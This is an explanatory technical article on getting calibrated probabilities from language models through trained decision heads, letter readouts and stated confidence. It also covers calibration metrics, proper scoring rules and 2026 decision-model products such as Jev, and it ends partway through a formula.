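# Reading decisions from a frozen language model: trained heads, calibrated probabilities and stated confidence

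## Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Most people use one as a chat system that writes out its answers, but much software needs only one answer from a short fixed list and the probability that it is right. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives typical cases, such as routing a support request, flagging a harmful message or checking a claim against a retrieved document.

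A program can get a probability from a language model in three ways. It can ask the model to write a percentage, look up the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes", or pass the model's internal state to a small function trained to output a probability. Each result can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1, but the three numbers are probabilities of different things.

### From text to logits

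The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a learned vector, to which the model adds a second vector for the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector at every position and returns a new one, using an operation called attention to mix in information from other positions. The vector that a layer returns for a position is called a hidden state. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes the first GPT model, which had twelve layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each.

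In GPT and most of its successors, a position cannot attend to the tokens after it, so only the hidden state at the last position can carry information from the whole prompt.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies that last hidden state, taken after the final layer, by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

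$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two candidates, it reduces to the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two logits.

To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs again. Hume (2026) explains in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked* that this is slow because each new token has to wait for the one before it, whereas a layer can process the tokens of a prompt together, since they are all available from the start. A readout is any way of taking a probability from the model's internals without generating text, and it usually needs only the first run.

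### Frozen weights and low-rank adapters

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Pretraining adjusts them over a very large body of text to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

Freezing a weight means keeping it unchanged during training. If every weight of the pretrained model (the backbone) is frozen, training changes only the part added on top, and a given prompt produces the same hidden states before and after. An engineer can therefore compute the hidden states once, store them, and fit any number of small functions to them.

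LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a compromise between freezing a model and retraining all of it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so a layer that computed $W_0x$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$. If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is small. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, and $r = 4$, the two new matrices hold 98,304 numbers, compared with about 151 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. Adapting only some of GPT-3's attention matrices in this way cut the file stored for each new version of the model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

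The word "frozen" is ambiguous when a model uses LoRA. A strictly frozen backbone has fixed weights and no adapters. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) keep the original weights frozen but attach adapters to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, which changes the hidden states at the top of the model.

### One ticket, three numbers

Hume's running example is a message to a support desk from a customer whose payouts have failed three times, though the bank sees nothing wrong. The question is whether this ticket should be escalated to a person at once.

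**The model writes "90%".** The program asks for an answer and a percentage, and the model writes "Yes, 90%". This is stated confidence, which research papers usually call verbalized confidence. The model produces the "90" as it produces any other text, from a distribution over what to write next, with perhaps 0.7 on "90", 0.2 on "80" and the rest scattered. The 0.7 is the probability of writing "90" and does not measure how often the model is right when it does so. Hume objects for this reason to software that treats stated percentages as probabilities. A model could write "90%" after every question, with a probability near 1 each time, because confident people in its training text tended to write that, and still be wrong on half the tickets.

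The only way to tell whether a written "90%" is accurate is to collect all the tickets on which the model wrote it and count how many it got right. Training can bring the stated confidence closer to the actual success rate. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions, using its actual success rate on questions of the same type as the target. They acknowledge that a question as easy as 10 × 10 could then get a low target because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications, so the confidence the model learned to write partly reflected the type of question.

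**The program reads the probability of "Yes".** The prompt ends with an instruction to reply Yes or No, and the model runs once. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.57, "No" gets 0.38 and all other tokens together get 0.05. Dropping the other tokens and rescaling gives "Yes" a probability of 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60. For a longer list of answers, the program labels the options A, B, C and so on, and rescales the letters' probabilities in the same way. This is the letter readout, and it needs no training. Rescaling usually discards little probability. In Deußer and colleagues' tests on two open models, the allowed codes held a median of 0.997 of the next-token probability in one model and 1.000 in the other.

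The model computes the 0.60 directly, but it is the probability that "Yes" is the next token after this exact prompt. Lin and colleagues point out that such probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim. When a claim has many paraphrases, each may be improbable even if the claim is certainly true. Fixed labels solve this paraphrase problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, note that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them if the model answers freely, whereas with lettered options it goes to a single letter.

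The probability that "Yes" comes next can still differ from the probability that the ticket needs escalating. The two can be close if prompts of this form are mostly followed by the correct answer in the training text. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the answer letters on multiple-choice questions. After further training on human preferences, the probabilities were less well calibrated until the researchers corrected them. The same method works for free-form answers if the model is given its own answer in a second prompt and asked whether it is true. The researchers call the resulting probability of "True" P(True).

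**A trained head maps the hidden state to P(yes).** The third way needs old tickets with known outcomes. The engineer runs each of them through the backbone, keeps the last hidden state $h$, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

agrees with the outcomes as closely as possible. This small function is a decision head. If a new ticket gives $w \cdot h + b = 0.85$, the head returns 0.70.

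That 0.70 estimates how often the label was "escalate" among training tickets with similar hidden states, so its meaning depends on where the labels came from. If they record what an overworked support team did, the head predicts the team's habits, mistakes included. If they record whether waiting cost the customer money, the same ticket may get a very different number. The label can even concern the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues trained a head to predict whether their model would answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers per question, and when 20 were right they put the question into the training set 20 times as "known" and 10 times as "not known", which makes the target two thirds. (They updated the whole model along with the head, so this backbone was not frozen.)

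### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its origin, a probability has to stand up against what happens. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be right. Now take ten answers given at 0.9, of which six are right. Accuracy is 0.6, the gap is 0.3, and the answers were overconfident. Ten is a small sample, but a forecaster who really was calibrated at 0.9 would do this badly only about 1.3% of the time.

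A reliability diagram shows such gaps across the whole range of confidence. It groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's confidence. Points for calibrated answers lie on the diagonal, and points for overconfident ones fall below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few answers.

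Expected calibration error, or ECE, compresses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, each weighted by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose that, besides the ten answers above, the model gives another thirty with a probability of 0.6, and eighteen of them are right. The second bin has no gap between probability and accuracy, because 18/30 = 0.6. The ECE over all forty answers is therefore 10/40 × 0.3 = 0.075.

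The choice of bins can change ECE considerably. Suppose ten answers at 0.82 are all right, and eight of ten answers at 0.98 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 1 has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so the measured error is zero. If the bin is split at 0.9, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.18 in each half. Deußer and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Such differences alone make ECE figures from different papers hard to compare. Yes/no questions can also be binned either by P(yes) or by confidence in the chosen answer. A ticket with P(yes) = 0.1 falls in a low bin under the first method but in a high bin under the second, because the chosen answer is "No" with a confidence of 0.9.

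A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one designed in 2016. The newer network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

Calibration alone is also a weak requirement. If 20% of tickets need escalating, a forecaster who reports this base rate, 0.2, for every ticket is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ticket to open first. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers score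 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, five of the six pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.83. When the score is P(yes), each pair consists of a ticket that needed escalating and one that did not. The base-rate forecaster ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as chance.

AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.83. A head that gave 0.51 to every ticket that needed escalation and 0.49 to every other ticket would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but, with ten equal bins of P(yes), an ECE of 0.49. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, depends on both calibration and ranking.

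### Where the design comes from

In 2016 Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the features at each layer of image-recognition networks without changing the networks. They called these classifiers probes and likened them to thermometers. In 2018, text classification methods instead retrained the pretrained model. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) introduced ULMFiT, which puts new classifier layers on a pretrained recurrent language model and then unfreezes the model layer by layer from the top. That same year, Radford and colleagues added a single linear layer on the last token's final hidden state for GPT, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, added one on the hidden state of a special marker at the front of the text. Both teams retrained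 all the pretrained weights together with the new layer. The idea became a product class on 14 September 2026, when the company TypeSafe announced Jev, which returns a probability for each answer declared in a request and writes no text. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, called it a "System One Model", while Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred "decision models". By mid-October Microsoft had a competitor on the market, Microsoft-Decision-1, as Smith (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. Geuter and colleagues place Jev in the line of the 2018 classifiers, and Hume inferred from about 10,000 calls to the service that it is a pretrained transformer with a direct readout, but TypeSafe has published neither its weights nor its training recipe. The open systems are easier to classify, since some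 read answer letters from an unchanged model and many others train LoRA adapters.

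## How a decision head is built and run

A request to a decision model contains the material to judge (the state), a question about it, and the answers the model may choose from. In Hume's sample request for the support ticket, the state is the customer's message. One question asks which team should handle the message and offers "payments", "account" and "other", each with a short description. Another asks whether the message needs urgent human attention, and its only answers are yes and no.

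### From the request to a probability

Ordinary code first turns the request into text. Geuter and colleagues put the state, the question and the options into a message in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. They label the options A, B, C and so on, and add an instruction to select one letter. The backbone then processes the tokens through all its layers once, in a single forward pass, without generating any text.

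The pass produces one hidden state for every token at every layer. With 300 tokens and a backbone of 60 layers whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers each, that makes about 92 million numbers. A head has to reduce them to one logit per answer, and the simplest head ignores nearly all of them. It reads a single vector $h$, the hidden state of the last token at one layer, and computes

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(z).$$

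The matrix $W$ has one row for each of the $K$ answers, and $b$ has one constant for each. If the logits for the three teams are 3.1, 0.4 and −0.3, softmax gives 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, as in Hume's invented example. A yes/no question needs only one row, with the logistic function in place of softmax. The escalation example uses this form, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$.

Such a head has one row per option, and each row has $d$ weights and a constant, where $d$ is the length of $h$. With four options and a hidden size of 5,120, the head has 4 × 5,121 = 20,484 numbers. A backbone with 27 billion weights has more than a million times as many.

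Softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, which suits a ticket that must go to exactly one team but not a ticket that may need several tags. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, describe the same problem in translation. The German "Ich werde anfangen" can become "I will begin" or "I will start", and softmax cannot give both "begin" and "start" a probability near 1. They left the language model unchanged and added a second output layer, which starts from the original layer's weights but applies a logistic function to each token's logit separately. In their translation tests, the new scores tracked quality better than the softmax probabilities did. The equivalent for support tickets is a separate yes/no question for each tag.

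### Choosing the layer and the position

Most heads read the last position, since in a causal model only that position can draw on the whole prompt. The choice of layer depends on the head. Geuter and colleagues read the state after the final layer because their head reuses part of the backbone's output matrix, which pretraining fitted to that layer. A probe trained from scratch can read any layer. Padolsey (2026), in *Don't let the LLM speak, just probe it*, reads the hidden state about 70% of the way up, on the view that the middle layers tend to hold rich representations of meaning. This also saves computation, since the layers above that point only have to run if the model must also generate text.

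A head can also combine many positions and layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built such heads for a chat system that has to check messages for harmful content. The chat model reads each message anyway, so a head on its hidden states can classify the message in the same pass and save the cost of a separate safety model. Their heads first merge the token vectors within each layer into one vector per layer, then merge the layer vectors into one, and finally apply a linear classifier. One of their merging methods is a scoring gate. For input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it computes

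$$s_i = \tanh(w \cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(s), \qquad v = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i x_i.$$

Only the vectors $w$ are trained. Each of the $L$ layers has its own $w$ for merging tokens, and one more $w$ merges the layers, which makes $(L+1)d$ trained numbers in total.

The gate computes a weighted average but cannot single out one word, because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1. The largest weight is therefore at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the smallest, and in a message of 300 tokens no token can get more than about 2.4% of the total. A third method, multi-head self-attention, mixes information between the vectors before the head averages them or takes their maximum, and it needs far more parameters.

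Meyoyan and Del Corro tested all three on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The ToxicChat column gives F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are toxic with the share of toxic messages the classifier catches. The other two columns give accuracy on film reviews (IMDB) and on short texts sorted by emotion.

| Merging method | Trained parameters | ToxicChat | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
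| Fixed average or maximum | 3,000–18,000 | 73.53 | 94.07 | 69.18 |
| Scoring gate | about 100,000 | 80.49 | 95.05 | 84.58 |
| Multi-head self-attention | about 35 million | 84.51 | 95.15 | 87.68 |

Learned merging adds little on film reviews, perhaps because the sentiment runs through the whole text, but it adds more than 15 points on Emotion. The closest baseline to reading a single position is MULI, which classifies from the logits for the first token of the reply. MULI beat the fixed average or maximum on three of the five datasets, including ToxicChat, where it scored 77.8, so a fixed average over everything can do worse than one well-chosen position. The scoring gate beat MULI on all five datasets, by 1.2 points on SST-2 (short film-review snippets) and by up to 20.5 points on Emotion.

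### Heads for options that change with every request

A head with one row per answer works only for the answers in its training data. If the support desk sets up a fourth team, the engineer has to collect labelled tickets for it and retrain the head. A decision model has to accept options written after its training ended.

**Letter rows.** The backbone's output matrix already has a row for the token "A", one for "B" and so on. The prompt defines what each letter stands for, so the same rows serve any question. Geuter and colleagues start from the sixteen rows for A to P and add a correction:

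$$z = W_0h + A\,\text{std}(h) + b$$

$W_0$ contains the letter rows and stays fixed. To compute $\text{std}(h)$, the program subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both measured once on the training data, which puts all coordinates of $h$ on a similar scale. Training changes $A$ and $b$, which start at zero, so the untrained head is exactly the letter readout. A question with $K$ options uses only the first $K$ logits. With a hidden size of 5,120, $A$ and $b$ together have 16 × 5,120 + 16 = 81,936 numbers.

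The correction adds nothing to the running cost. With $\mu$ for the means and $s$ for the standard deviations, the formula rearranges to

$$z = \bigl(W_0 + A\,\text{diag}(1/s)\bigr)h + \bigl(b - A(\mu/s)\bigr),$$

which is again one matrix and one constant vector. (Gemma models are an exception, because they squash their logits smoothly into a limited range and Geuter and colleagues keep that step for $W_0h$.) They trained the correction jointly with LoRA adapters; training the head alone brought little or no benefit.

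Labeling the options with numbers instead of letters would remove the limit of sixteen. Geuter and colleagues measured 80.5 points with numbers and 79.6 with letters on an untrained Gemma 4 31B, using a scale that averages calibration and accuracy corrected for guessing. They kept the letters because a number takes one forward pass per digit and another to mark its end.

A program can also omit the labels and compare the probabilities the backbone assigns to the text of each option. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, tried both methods on an untuned Qwen3.8-27B in twelve languages. Brier skill, the improvement in Brier score over uniform guessing on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 with lettered options and 0.41 with option texts.

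**The pointer readout.** This head compares vectors, so it needs no labels and has no fixed number of rows. Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lev-3B*, took it from Kev, an open system with an interface like Jev's, and used it to classify computer logs. The prompt has a marker after each option and a decision marker at the very end. The head reads $h_k$, the hidden state at the marker that closes option $k$, and $h_d$, the one at the decision marker. Since attention runs only backwards, $h_k$ can reflect the state, the question, option $k$ and the options before it, while $h_d$ can reflect everything. Two trained projections shorten these vectors to $d_p$ numbers each, giving $u = Qh_d + q$ for the decision and $v_k = Rh_k + r$ for option $k$. The logit is their scaled dot product:

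$$z_k = \frac{u \cdot v_k}{\sqrt{d_p}}$$

Suppose $d_p = 2$, the decision vector projects to (2, 1), and three options project to (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The dot products are 4, 1 and −2. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ and applying softmax gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01.

The same projections score every option, so the size of the head does not depend on the number of options, $K$. With a hidden size of 5,120 and $d_p = 256$, the head would have about 2.6 million parameters. Lev-3B uses one head both to classify logs as ordinary or anomalous and to choose from a list of 130 attack techniques. Betthauser and colleagues trained the projections together with LoRA adapters on Granite-4.1-3B-Base, so their backbone is not strictly frozen. They also shuffled the options during training, because later options can attend to earlier ones.

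Betthauser and colleagues warn that the probabilities depend on the list of options. If a log records harmless activity and the list contains only attack techniques, softmax still gives the attacks probabilities that add up to 1. Kev's training code can replace the correct option with "none of the above" in some examples, which trains the head on lists where no specific option fits.

Padolsey uses a head with a single yes/no output and writes the criterion in English in the prompt, so the question can vary. The prompt contains a text, such as "I used to hate this product, but honestly now I love it", and a criterion, such as "The writer currently likes the product", and ends with the word "Assessment:". The head reads the hidden state at that point and passes it through a small multilayer perceptron, which is a stack of linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Isotonic regression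 then fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies.

A frontier model generates the training set, a few thousand combinations of criterion, text and label. Because the criteria vary widely, the head has to learn to detect whether a text meets the criterion in the prompt, not just whether it has one property such as sarcasm. The head can then handle criteria that were not in the training set. It can also reproduce the frontier model's labelling mistakes.

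Padolsey built this on IBM's Granite 4.0 micro and judges that the unmodified backbone provides most of the performance. An optional LoRA adapter improves it. To create the training data, the frontier model is given the correct label and writes a one-sentence verdict with a reason. The adapter is then trained to produce that sentence after "Assessment:". In use, the program stops before the sentence begins and reads the hidden state at that point.

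### Sharing the state between questions

Applications often involve many questions about one document. Suppose the state has 8,000 tokens and there are 50 questions of 60 tokens each. Fifty separate requests process 50 × 8,060 = 403,000 tokens. If the backbone processes the state only once, the total is 8,000 + 50 × 60 = 11,000 tokens.

Causal attention lets the program run the state once for all the questions. Tokens in the state cannot attend to a question that comes after them, so their hidden states are the same whichever question follows. At each layer, later tokens need only two vectors from each earlier token, a key and a value. The program stores these in a key–value cache when it runs the state, then runs the questions as parallel branches that all read the same cache.

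Putting all fifty questions into one ordinary prompt would also take 11,000 tokens, but the fiftieth question's tokens could attend to the other forty-nine questions, so its answer might change with their wording or order. An attention mask prevents this by letting each question's tokens attend only to the state and the question's own text. If each question's position numbers also start right after the state, its answer matches that of a separate request, apart from rounding. Betthauser and colleagues isolate the questions in Lev-3B this way.

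The shared version reduces attention by a factor of 29, somewhat less than the factor of 37 for tokens, because every question token still has to attend to all 8,000 state tokens. It computes attention for about 56 million pairs of tokens, compared with about 1.6 billion for the separate requests.

Sharing a cached state across questions also means that the backbone must encode the state before it sees any question, so it cannot adapt the encoding to the question. Geuter and colleagues switched three of their four models to bidirectional attention, which lets earlier tokens attend to later ones. If the state's tokens can attend to the question, their hidden states change with each question and the cache cannot be reused.

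Hosted services support the same use. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists prompt caching for reused context, and *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives a limit of 400 questions per request.

### Jev's three question types

Jev accepts a state and as many questions as fit in its context window. Willison describes three types of question. For a choice question, Jev returns a probability for each option in a list. For a score question, it returns a position on a scale of ordered levels, each with a description. A yes/no question has the type "noul", short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution of a single event that either happens or doesn't. The unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド* gives limits of 255 options for a choice and two to ten levels for a score.

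Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reports Jev's answers for a ticket about a payout that had failed for the third time in a week. Jev gave probabilities of 0.97 to "billing", 0.89 to the customer needing a reply that day, and 0.07 to a refund request. On a frustration scale of calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry, it gave "frustrated" a probability of 0.66 and an expected level of 2.34, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. If the levels are numbered from zero and the remaining 0.34 is all on "angry", the average is 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34.

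An expected level can mislead when the probabilities are split. If "calm" and "frustrated" each have a probability of 0.5, the expected level is 1, "mildly annoyed", even though that level has a probability of 0. Jev also returns the full distribution, which shows the split.

Choice and score answers come with a separate confidence value. One simple way to define such a value is to rescale the top probability so that an even spread over $K$ options gives 0 and certainty gives 1:

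$$c = \frac{K p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

This formula does not fit the example response from TypeSafe's quick-start page that *Jev 図解ガイド* reproduces. There the probabilities are 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 and the confidence is 0.596, whereas the formula gives 0.76. A measure based on entropy, which reflects how the probability is spread over all the options, comes much closer:

$$c = 1 + \frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

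The formula gives 0.594, and rounding in the three probabilities can explain the difference from 0.596. One example is not enough to establish which formula Jev uses, but it shows that the confidence value is not the probability of the chosen answer. A program that acts only above 0.7 would accept this answer if it used the probability, 0.84, but reject it if it used the confidence value, 0.596.

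### What TypeSafe has published and what Hume inferred

TypeSafe has published few details of how Jev works internally. Almeida lists a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all outputs in a single query, and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The announcement gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. TypeSafe also promises that Jev never returns an answer of the wrong type. Any head that applies softmax to the declared options has this property because it can't output anything else, though it can still choose the wrong option.

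Hume inferred Jev's internal design by sending requests with contexts of different lengths, changing the order of the questions, and looking for patterns in the response times and answers. A model that shares its state across questions should take little extra time for an extra question, and isolated questions should get the same answers in any order. Hume concluded that it is probably a causal transformer that encodes the state once, runs each question in its own branch and reads the probabilities directly.

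The backbone may also be a sparse mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights, but Hume considers this guess much less well supported than the shared computation and the direct readout. Part of the argument for it is that the design would suit the task. Response times also cannot be used to determine which weights training changed, so Jev may have a frozen backbone with a small head, a backbone with adapters, or a backbone that TypeSafe retrained completely.

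### The systems that followed

Competitors appeared within weeks, and most adopted the same three question types, which OpenAI calls predicate, choice and score. OpenAI built its Decisions API with its closed model GPT-6 Luna and made it generally available on 22 October 2026. Unlike Jev, the API accepts images, and it costs 10 cents per million input tokens (Willison, 2026, *Release*). Microsoft offers yes/no, choice and score as ready-made steps for automated workflows (Microsoft, 2026, *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps*). These steps use Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft post-trained from the open model Qwen3.5-9B (Kim and Qardahji, 2026, *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*).

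Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two open-source models, Clef and Clef-flash, and a service for fine-tuning decision models on a customer's data. The tags on Cloudflare's *clef* model card list Qwen3.8. Šuppa and Kopčan ran both models and their backbones from public weights, and recorded what other makers say about their own models.

| System | Maker | Backbone | Basis for the backbone |
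|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe | undisclosed | – |
| Decisions API | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna (closed) | maker's statement |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Microsoft | Qwen3.5-9B | maker's statement |
| Clef | Cloudflare | Qwen3.8-27B | checked by Šuppa and Kopčan |
| Clef-flash | Cloudflare | Qwen3.5-9B | checked by Šuppa and Kopčan |
| pplx-decider | Perplexity | Qwen3.8-27B | maker's statement |
| Kev-4B | Palmer | Qwen3.5-4B | maker's statement |
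| d1 | Liquid AI | undisclosed | – |
| Mercury Decide | Inception | undisclosed | – |
| Solar Decide | Upstage | undisclosed | – |

Solar Decide rejects choice questions with more than 26 options, the number of letters in the alphabet. This is weak evidence that its head reads the answer as a letter, since the limit could also be arbitrary.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also released a model. Kerner (2026) reports in *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot* that data platforms including Databricks and Snowflake have published support or instructions for decision models.

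Projects that disclose their backbone do not always keep it frozen. Clef, Clef-flash and pplx-decider are fine-tuned versions of Qwen models. Among the smaller open projects that Geuter and colleagues list, Plumb, JevK5, Hopper and reflex train LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, while decider retrains all of its backbone's weights on about 95 datasets. SemIf, Cygnet and deck31b read the answer letters from an existing model without any training.

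## Training a head with proper scoring rules

To train a head, an engineer chooses a loss, which measures how far a forecast was from the outcome, and adjusts the head's weights to minimize the average loss over the labelled tickets. Each label is either 1 (the ticket needed a person) or 0 (it didn't), not a probability. If 70% of similar tickets need a person, the choice of loss determines whether the head learns to return 0.7 or 1 for them.

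### Losses that are lowest at the true probability

Suppose an event happens with probability $q$ and the head reports $p$. If $\ell(p,1)$ is the loss when the event happens and $\ell(p,0)$ the loss when it doesn't, the expected loss is

$$L(p) = q\,\ell(p,1) + (1-q)\,\ell(p,0).$$

The loss is a proper scoring rule if no report has a lower expected loss than $p = q$, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper is the usual reference for the general theory. Some authors reverse the sign and maximise a score instead, which is equivalent.

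The Brier score goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on checking weather forecasts. For a yes/no event it costs $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so

$$L(p) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = 2(p-q).$$

The slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the minimum is at $p = q$. Multiplying out gives $L(p) = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is the loss from reporting a probability other than $q$, and the second is the loss from the event's randomness, which no forecaster can avoid. With $q = 0.7$, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

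The log score costs $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Machine-learning papers call it cross-entropy, and it is the standard loss for classifiers. Its minimum is in the same place:

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

With $q = 0.7$, the expected cost is 0.61 for a report of 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9, and infinite for 1.

A reward can increase with the probability placed on the right answer and still train the head to be overconfident. Suppose the reward is $p$ when the event happens and $1-p$ when it doesn't. If the event's true probability is $q = 0.7$, the expected reward is $0.3 + 0.4p$, which rises from 0.58 at $p = 0.7$ to its maximum of 0.70 at $p = 1$. A head trained on this reward learns which answer is likelier and reports it as certain.

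With a proper loss, the engineer never needs to know $q$. If ten training tickets share the same hidden state and seven of them needed escalation, their average loss is lowest when the head returns 0.7. In practice no two hidden states are identical, but a linear head has to give similar outputs to similar states, which has much the same effect.

### How the log, Brier and ranked probability scores differ

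Under every strictly proper scoring rule, expected loss is lowest when the head reports the true probability. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize other reports, which matters because training never reaches that optimum. The table covers an event that did not happen. Its last two columns give the slope of the loss with respect to the head's logit, which determines how strongly one example changes the weights.

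| Reported $p$ | Log loss | Brier loss | Log slope, $p$ | Brier slope, $2p^2(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

As the head becomes more confident in the wrong answer, the log loss grows without limit and its gradient with respect to the logit stays large. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, and its gradient almost vanishes for the most confident mistakes. The Brier loss is therefore slow to correct those mistakes when the label is right, but it also keeps one wrong label from dominating training. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) adds the two losses together for this reason. The sum is strictly proper because both losses are.

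With more than two options, the Brier score is $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. With two options, this is twice the yes/no version. The log score is still $-\ln p$ of the right option and does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread. If the right team got 0.6, the log loss is 0.51 whether the other two teams got 0.4 and 0 or 0.2 each, but the Brier score is 0.32 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

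Neither score takes account of order. Suppose a customer is "frustrated" on the scale calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry. One head puts 0.6 on "frustrated" and 0.4 on "angry"; another puts the 0.4 on "calm". Both have the same log loss and the same Brier score, although the second is further off. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities instead:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2.$$

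It gives 0.053 to the first head and 0.107 to the second. Each term is the Brier loss for the yes/no question "is the level at most $k$?", so the sum is proper too. Antunes and colleagues add this sum to the log loss for score questions, but leave open whether doing so improves the results.

Proper losses also work with soft labels. If three of four annotators want a ticket escalated, the target can be 0.75. Under the log and Brier scores, this trains the head just as four copies of the ticket would, with three labelled yes and one labelled no. Kadavath and colleagues used such copies to build their target of two thirds. Rounding the target to the majority answer moves the optimal prediction for this ticket to 1 and should make a head overconfident. Geuter and colleagues tried rounding with LoRA adapters and found no measurable effect. Their combined score for accuracy and calibration changed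 by −0.2 ± 2.1 points out of 100. They fitted temperatures after training, which may have removed some of the overconfidence.

An engineer can also design a rule for the probabilities that matter most in use. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, build a score from a weight function $w(c)$. For a reported probability $p$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$s(p,y) = \int_0^p w(c)\,(y-c)\,dc.$$

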